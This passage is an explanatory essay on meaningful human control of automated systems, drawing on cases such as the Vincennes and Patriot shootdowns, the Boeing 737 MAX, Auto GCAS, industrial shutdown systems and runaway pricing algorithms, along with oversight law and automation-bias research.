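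Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his account, a person knows that children are in a building only if she would believe it when they were there and would not when they weren't. A weapon under human control must pass the same test, and must then change its behaviour in the way the people responsible for it have reason to want.

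A system can get the right answers without tracking the features that matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for it. The person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive.

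The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks but assume that commanders will deal with it. The commanders accept responsibility for the weapon but believe it is more accurate than it is. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so nobody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such a case contains a responsibility gap even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

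A system can satisfy both conditions with nobody watching. Suppose a driverless shuttle cannot cope with cyclists, so the city builds it a separate lane that they cannot enter. The shuttle stops for anything else in its path. An engineer has tested it, knows its limits and accepts that she will have to answer for it. When it runs at night while she sleeps, none of the four conditions for live control holds, yet the shuttle still responds to the reasons that matter in its lane, and its behaviour can be traced back to her. Much of the control comes from the lane. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) calls the possibility of control with nobody watching central to the concept, and describes it as control by people who are not in operational control.

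Meaningful control doesn't make a system good. A commander who wants a military advantage may knowingly use a weapon that cannot avoid harming civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count that weapon as under control, since it does what she intends and she is plainly to blame.

Wood (2026), a philosopher who works on military technology, thinks the tracking condition demands too much. His office thermostat keeps the room at 72°F. If a visiting colleague needs it warmer because of a medical condition, Wood has a moral reason to raise the setting, but the thermostat cannot detect that reason. He says he still controls the thermostat and any failure is his own. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, even though he uses it with gross negligence. No rule of international law requires a weapon to track reasons, because that duty falls on the people who use it.

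Wood is right about where the duty falls. But the man who fires into the air controls the gun and not where the bullets land, which is what people who demand control over weapons mostly worry about. The tracking condition is useful because it concerns the outcome, specifically whether the weapon would not have fired if there had been a good reason not to.

### Whether more autonomy means less control

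Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can and should combine a high degree of autonomy in a system with a high degree of human control over it. One objection is that nobody can have both. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to meet requirements for human control, and proposes talking about command instead.

Live supervision conflicts with autonomy, because a gun that waits for a sailor loses the seconds that automation was meant to save. But more autonomy can improve tracking. A shuttle that learns to recognise cyclists responds to more of the things people care about than one that needs its own lane, though tracing tends to become harder because fewer people can predict what a more complicated system will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would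 have to assess before launching an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance of enemy tampering, and whether staff could switch it off at once. They doubt that commanders can do all this at present, even if official procedures require it.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed what it found, but it could not identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to do that, so Aegis was decision support for this purpose. Captain Rogers gave the order to fire.

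The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a crew member tried to query the airliner's transponder and received a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code. He had pointed the query at the airport, and its range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so he may have picked up a different plane. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputed the identification.

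The ship sent warnings and got no answer. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the possible threat, and the aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, another crew member began to report that it was losing height, although it was climbing. Rogers gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

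Investigators found that Aegis had collected accurate data, but they never fully explained the mistake about altitude. Bode and Watts suggest it happened because Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane descending. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which shared the same radar data, did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

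Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his review of the investigation that these errors probably did not decide the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was not a detached judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first announced, wrongly, that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. But if he was right about the label, the crew had been working under a default that treated an unknown aircraft as hostile unless it was shown to be harmless within five minutes. Rogers had the authority and the means to hold fire, but the facts he needed, which were already in the ship's computers, did not reach him in time. Crowe recommended studying whether the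 large screens could show "ascending" or "descending" beside each aircraft.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. Its software sorts objects in the sky into aircraft and several kinds of missile, mainly by how they fly, and shows the result to its two operators as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself unless they stop it, and they may have only seconds to do so. The US Army ran Patriot in largely automatic modes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each one.

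On 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The battery queried the jet's identification system, which would normally have marked it as friendly, and got no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the identification system had probably lost power, although it appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, and they launched the interceptor themselves.

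Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. According to the British inquiry, they covered many such missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The UK Ministry of Defence also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that the battery was working apart from the wider network, which FlightGlobal links to the state of its communications equipment. A crew working this way has few other sources of information to check its screen against.

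American investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, 2004). British investigators added that the Army trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The operators therefore did roughly what automatic mode would have done, and about what they were trained to do.

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). A false ballistic missile track appeared, and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved thought of the order as preparation, but it was the last human decision before the battery fired. Earlier in the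 campaign, an F-16 pilot had attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto him. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft.

| Condition | *Vincennes* | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the system was doing | Poor: the crew misreported accurate data | Partial: the crew saw the label but had little to check it against |
| Understanding why | Poor: the crew did not trace the false code to its source | Poor: the crew did not know how unreliable the label was |
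| Time | Less than five minutes, during a gun battle | About one minute |
| Means to hold fire | Yes | Yes |

The airliner might have been saved if operators had trusted the machine's data more, and the Tornado if they had trusted it less. No simple instruction can tell operators how much to trust the data, because they would have to know in each case which mistake they were about to make. The Army had made this judgment harder. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, found that the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training as it grew more confident in automatic mode.

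### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, had warned against that decision twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then usually to watch the system and take over when it fails.

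Automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and people are worse suited to both jobs than to controlling the process by hand. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose the skill, yet they must take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the task is hardest. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

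Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person. The Army did the opposite with Patriot. Her paper argues from cases and earlier research rather than from an experiment. The later meta-analysis of 18 experiments found the pattern she described, though there are doubts about whether it applies to professionals.

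### Recent tests of whether overseers catch errors

Newer experiments have tested professionals more often, but mostly with AI that gives advice. They are therefore more relevant to a person who must approve an action than to one who watches a system that is already acting.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the gap on the other three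 was about 24 points. The experiment was small and used written cases, but these doctors had more preparation than most overseers get.

In the 2026 study *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. These results are less alarming than the Pakistani ones, and a hospital could reasonably accept the 7% rate in return for better estimates on average.

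Unfairness is harder for an overseer to detect, because a single biased recommendation may look sensible. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some worked with a system that discriminated and others with one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. A stop button would not have helped, because they saw no reason to press it. Someone who compared several hundred recommendations might have found the pattern.

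### Weapons that nobody supervises

If people are this unreliable as supervisors, designers could focus instead on control before the system runs. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control that designers build in before an engagement from the ability to override a machine during it. Wood argues that the first kind can be enough, and that an army may permissibly use a weapon that nobody can watch or recall.

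Wood starts from weapons that few people object to. If every attack needed direct human control, armies would have to give up many anti-missile systems. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building also cannot call it back or choose where each fragment goes. He controls it by judging beforehand whether a grenade is acceptable there. Wood thinks the user of an autonomous weapon can control it in the same way, as an extension of her will, by fixing the place, the time and the settings that define a target, provided she knows the weapon's limits well enough to foresee what it will do.

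One of his proposals is to require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires. Suppose radar, sound and ground vibration sensors would each mistake a bulldozer for a tank 20% of the time and recognise a real tank 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will mistake the bulldozer for a tank only 0.8% of the time, and all three will still recognise a real tank 86% of the time. But a bulldozer is heavy and loud, so when the sound sensor mistakes it for a tank, the vibration sensor probably will too. The actual false-alarm rate could therefore be far closer to 20% than to 0.8%.

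Wood contrasts such weapons with AI that recommends targets. People who defer to its recommendations still make the formal decision, but they don't use their own judgement. He thinks this can do as much harm as an autonomous weapon, or more. The Tornado case supports him, because the operators fired by hand but mostly followed the software's assessment.

The same case also counts against Wood. People had written the criteria for anti-radiation missiles calmly and well in advance, as he recommends, and the criteria were too wide. Exercising control beforehand avoids last-minute pressure but gives up the final chance to notice a mistake. Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Patriot losses. They consider control at the moment of use decisive, and want international law to prohibit weapons that are too fast or complex for an operator to understand and question.

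Wood's conclusion seems right for cases like missiles flying at a warship, where little is lost by deciding about the whole class in advance. He limits it by assuming that users act in good faith, ruling out weapons that keep learning in the field, and accepting that other legal and moral principles may still forbid a particular use. His argument shows that a lack of live supervision does not by itself make a weapon impermissible. But an army can't use it to show that its planners foresaw enough, and those planners have the same incentive to trust the machine as the crews did.

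### Laws that require oversight

Since the late 1980s, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody defined the phrase. According to Hawley, an army can satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Patriot operated under that law in 2003.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For most uses of AI that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric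 features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The article therefore covers three of the four conditions quite well, but it sets no minimum time. A maker could argue that a ten-second window is effective, and a regulator would have to show that it isn't. The Act also leaves out military systems, and its definition of AI does not cover a thermostat with a fixed rule.

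None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to public authorities. In the 2030s, a hospital could therefore be using an AI-controlled insulin pump that never had to meet Article 14.

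Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, published the best-known criticism of such rules before the EU adopted the Act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and makes two objections. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask, since they often fail to spot an algorithm's bad advice and sometimes override its good advice. The second is that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person may then take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan.

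The experiments since then mostly support his first objection, and the Joint Research Centre's result is close to a direct test of it. Telling people about automation bias does not stop them from having it, and the doctors in Pakistan had been trained. Training is still the usual answer, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk AI must make sure their overseers are competent.

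A better reply is that oversight can be worth having even if it misses a lot. A reviewer who catches only half of a system's dangerous errors still makes it safer, as long as the owner does not use her presence to justify installing a worse one. A stop button is useful for failures that anyone can see, such as a pump that has emptied itself into a patient. Article 14 also requires the maker, who can redesign the screen, to make oversight possible, whereas many of the policies Green criticised only required officials to use judgement.

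This reply depends on knowing how much a given overseer catches, and companies can measure that. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether the screener notices. A bank could do the same by slipping 50 wrong recommendations into a loan officer's ordinary work and intercepting them before they affected a customer. If she caught 20, the bank would know that she catches about 40% of such errors, give or take 14 points. It could then change the display or the workload and test her again. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but a regulator could reasonably ask for one before accepting that oversight is effective.

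## When the automatic response overrides the operator

People are unreliable at catching a machine's errors, and they also make errors themselves. Some systems therefore monitor a process that a person is running and take over when that person is too slow, mistaken or unconscious.

In a common type of nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When power, pressure or another reading passes a set limit, the shutdown system cuts the current and the rods fall, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure also releases the rods. The fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% of full power, so pumps must keep cooling it.

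At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the control rods dropped seconds after the first fault, as intended. Then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was too full and cut the flow, which caused about half of the core to melt. American standards for reactor protection require an automatic safety action to run to completion once it starts, but they allow deliberate intervention of the kind the operators made here.

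### Shutting down a chemical plant

The international standard IEC 61511 covers shutdown systems in chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Under it, the owner must work out how bad an accident would be and use that to determine how reliable the protection must be.

For example, two liquids might react in a vessel and give off heat, which cooling water carries away. An ordinary control loop keeps the pressure near 10 bar. If the cooling fails, the reaction speeds up and the vessel could burst within minutes. An alarm sounds at 12 bar so that the operator can respond. At 15 bar, a shutdown system acts regardless of what the operator is doing.

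The shutdown system has three pressure sensors of its own, because a fault in the control loop's sensor may have caused the trouble. When at least two of the three read above 15 bar, a separate computer trips the plant, or shuts it down. It cuts the current to a small valve, which lets compressed air escape, and springs then close two feed valves, one after the other in the supply pipe. The reaction soon runs out of material and the vessel cools, which is the plant's safe state. A cut cable or a loss of compressed air also closes the feed valves, so many faults in the system lead to the same safe state.

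Suppose the cooling fails about once in ten years, and the owner will accept at most one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2% of the time. This target falls in level 2 (0.1% to 1%) of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61511.

Voting between sensors reduces both kinds of error. If each sensor independently gives a false trip with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three do so together is

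3p² (1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. The same formula gives the chance of missing high pressure when each sensor fails to register it 1% of the time.

| Sensors that must agree | False trip | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two sensors can make either false trips or missed trips very rare, but only by doubling the rate of the other. A third sensor makes both rare. False trips matter even though they leave the plant safe, because restarting it is expensive and has its own dangers, and staff tired of needless shutdowns may bypass the system.

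### Failures with a shared cause

The 0.03% figure depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one in ten of each sensor's failures comes from something that disables all three, such as ice in a shared pipe or a technician who miscalibrates them all. The chance of a miss is then about 0.12%, four times as high, and shared causes account for 0.10 percentage points of that. Using different kinds of sensor, connecting them at different points and having different people maintain them would help more than adding sensors of the same kind, which would make little difference.

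The sensors now take up more than half of the 0.2% target. If each feed valve sticks 1% of the time, and the same share of failures has a common cause as for the sensors, both valves will stick together about 0.11% of the time. This brings the total to 0.23%, which misses the target. The owner could test the valves twice as often. If faults build up steadily between tests, that would halve each valve's chance of sticking and bring the total down to about 0.18%, leaving a little of the target for computer failures.

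These figures mean little if nobody maintains the equipment. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the level got too high, but it failed because staff had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

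### Automatic emergency braking

A car with automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to track what is ahead, and software estimates whether the car will hit it. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, defines such a system as one that brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is already braking.

The best evidence that automatic emergency braking works comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers, NHTSA and the research organisation MITRE. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), researchers combined carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. Vehicles with the system had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and the reduction grew from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models (MITRE, 2025). Braking too late to prevent a crash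 can still make it less severe, and PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* found a reduction of nearly 60% in rear-end crashes with injuries for the newest models.

The result for people outside cars is much weaker. Vehicles with braking designed to detect pedestrians had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and people in wheelchairs. These figures don't come from a randomised trial, and people who buy cars with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully. More careful driving could explain much of a 9% difference, but it could hardly explain much of a 49% difference.

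Studies of this kind also provide little information about braking when there is no obstacle. When a car stops suddenly on a clear road, the driver behind may hit it, so false alarms can harm people who never bought the system. The harm can be greater with lorries. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report from the American trucking press, describes 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, with some trucks stopping completely in a travel lane. Truckers have also blamed overpass shadows and guardrails along curves for false braking.

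### The American braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by 1 September 2029. Vehicles must avoid contact with a test car at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

Carmakers asked the regulator to reconsider requiring automatic braking to avoid all contact. They argued that cars would have to brake earlier, and so would brake more often when nothing was in the way. Their trade group calculated that in one test, where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to identify the pedestrian and start braking. A human driver following behind could not react that fast.

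NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the feared increase in false braking was speculative. The rule includes two tests for false braking, but the agency admitted that they are not comprehensive and that it lacked the data to say how often false braking happens. Its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same. Since it estimated the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, false braking would have to get much worse to cancel them. That is a fair argument for the rule as a whole, but it doesn't help a driver whose particular model is prone to false braking. For such models, NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls.

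The rule also bans any control whose only purpose is to switch off the automatic braking. Volkswagen supplied European data on more than 30,000 cars that had such a control. Drivers turned the system off on fewer than 0.005% of 12 million trips. NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ in the United States. But the figures suggest that an off switch reduces safety only a little where drivers find the system useful.

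The deadline for the automatic emergency braking mandate is still September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for comment and the old date stands until a final rule replaces it, although some news reports treated the delay as settled. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and the agency is asking for data on false braking. In 2024 NHTSA was more optimistic, noting that the share of tested models that always avoided a stationary car at 43.5 mph had risen from 10% to 56% in a year.

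The carmakers' court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the two-year delay unnecessary. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work.

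### Keeping fighter jets off the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control.

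*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article by Shapiro, describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. Less than four seconds before the jet would have hit the ground, its automatic system pulled it out of the dive.

Engineers had a working version in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of flawed accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out how many hours each type of aircraft had flown. When he included those hours, he found that the main cause of most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft was pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, rather than combat or mechanical failure. In later tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights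 without a failure.

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* (2026) adds three F-22s. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. These counts have no comparison group, and counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, though this is easy to judge when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

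Pilots at first fiercely resisted the system, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). They had reason to be wary, because earlier systems had warned them of crashes that were not imminent. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues noted in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998) that pilots quickly learned to ignore such warnings. An automatic manoeuvre is harder to ignore, and a needless manoeuvre could spoil an attack or endanger jets flying close together.

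The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) ranked its aims: first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot's flying, and only then to prevent collisions. The system waits until the last moment, by which time a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. Pilots can also override it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots came to trust the system because it avoided needless activations and flew much as they would have flown themselves. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, an Auto GCAS engineer recalls pilots telling him to take them "out of the loop" for the last split seconds, because if they were still heading for the ground by then, they had clearly misunderstood the situation. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets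 and Growlers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

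On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down soon after take-off. The captain raised it again with a thumb switch on the control column, which stopped MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He did this more than twenty times. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

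Two other switches would have cut the power to the stabiliser motor. A different crew had used them when the same aircraft had the same fault the evening before, and had flown on safely. But neither crew knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and it made the two pilots' speed displays disagree, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent emergencies at once. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted push within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested pilots' reactions with those other alarms going off.

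After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the cut-off switches. Four months later, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air on the tail. They apparently restored the power to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

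Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the US authorities cleared a redesigned version in November 2020.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crashes | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sensors | Used one of two | Does nothing if the two differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Limit on repetition | Could act again five seconds after each correction | Acts once per episode of high readings |
| Limit on strength | Could overpower the control column | Pilot can always offset it with the column |
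| Warning that sensors disagree | Worked only on aircraft with an optional display | Works on all aircraft |
| Information for pilots | Absent from the flight manual | In the manual and in simulator training |

Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but MCAS did not require that information. If it acts only when both sensors agree, false activations become very rare and misses roughly double. This trade-off would be unacceptable for the chemical vessel, where a miss means an explosion, but it suits MCAS because pilots rarely need its help and can fly the aircraft without it.

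A third sensor does not guarantee safety either. In 2008 an Airbus A330 with three such sensors pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its data units had sent brief false spikes, and a flaw in the flight software let them through.

### When an override respects human control

The chemical plant's shutdown stops a process, while MCAS started a movement in an aircraft that had to keep flying. Stopping is usually safer to automate, because a false trip mostly costs money. But a lorry that stops in a fast lane is in danger, a shut-down reactor still needs its pumps, and power stations that all disconnect at once can bring down a grid. Auto GCAS starts a violent manoeuvre, but a false activation usually leaves the jet only a little higher than the pilot wanted. Designers therefore have to consider what the response would do to people if the sensor were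 wrong.

How easily an operator should be able to cancel an automatic response depends on the harm that a false response or a mistaken cancellation could do. At Three Mile Island, operators were able to turn down the emergency pumps, and it would have been better if they had left them alone. Where a false response does little harm and a mistaken cancellation could be disastrous, the designer has good reason to make cancelling difficult. With MCAS, a false response could kill everyone on board. The pilots could in principle cancel it, but each use of the thumb switch gained them only a short time before MCAS pushed the nose down again and they had to notice and correct it. Having to cancel a response repeatedly takes up the attention an operator needs to find the cause.

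An operator can also remain in control while choosing not to cancel the automatic response. When a small aircraft lost cabin pressure near Denver in December 2025, its emergency system flew the approach, radioed the control tower and landed with two pilots in the cockpit. The aircraft's owner said in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* that the pilots were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned.

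F-16 pilots knew what Auto GCAS would do and came to accept it, which is much like deciding in advance to let it take over whenever they are about to hit the ground. These cases are alike because hardly any pilot in that position wants to continue, and avoiding the crash matters far more to the pilot than whatever action the system overrides. Pilots of the 737 MAX could not make that kind of decision about software they had never heard of. Drivers are in between, because the owner's manual describes automatic braking but many of them first learn how it behaves when the car brakes by itself.

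Telling operators about an automatic system is not enough if the system is badly designed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew flew after Boeing had disclosed MCAS, and they still could not save the aircraft.

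## What happens when automatic systems respond to each other

The pilots of the 737 MAX lost control of a single system. People can also lose control when several systems each work as their owners intended. This is because the result depends on how the systems react to one another, and often nobody is in charge of those interactions.

Two booksellers' pricing programs provided a harmless example in April 2011. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a colleague in his biology laboratory went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the prices repeatedly and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price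 at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if anyone ordered it. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about seven weeks to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, which came on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97.

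Both sellers could see their prices, knew their own rules and had weeks in which they could have changed a price at any time, but the spiral came from the product of the two factors, which neither seller had chosen. With profnath's rule in place, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices climb forever, and bordeebook could not have learned this by checking its own program. A price ceiling of $500 in either program would have stopped the climb.

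### How the responses add up

Suppose bad news lowers a share price by s. The fall sets off automatic sales, which lower the price by a further g times s. That second fall sets off more sales, and so on. If g is below 1, the total fall is

s + gs + g²s + … = s/(1 − g)

A 1% shock becomes 2% when g is 0.5, 10% when g is 0.9 and 20% when g is 0.95. When g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a willing buyer or a halt in trading. For the booksellers, g was 1.268, because each day's price rise was 1.268 times the previous day's.

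The same formula shows how a market can be under nobody's control even when each firm controls its own program. Ten firms might each run a program that responds to a 1% fall in price by selling enough to lower the price by another 0.09%. A firm that tests its program alone finds that a 1% shock grows to 1.1%, and reasonably approves it. When all ten run together, g is 0.9 and the same shock grows to 10%. An eleventh firm with the same program raises g to 0.99, and a twelfth raises it above 1. A regulator who inspected the programs one at a time would still approve all twelve, because each alone increases the shock only to 1.1%.

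In practice, g also changes from minute to minute. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, treats it as how far each dollar of forced selling moves the price, multiplied by how many dollars of forced selling a further fall triggers. Each dollar moves the price further when buyers withdraw, as they tend to do in a crisis.

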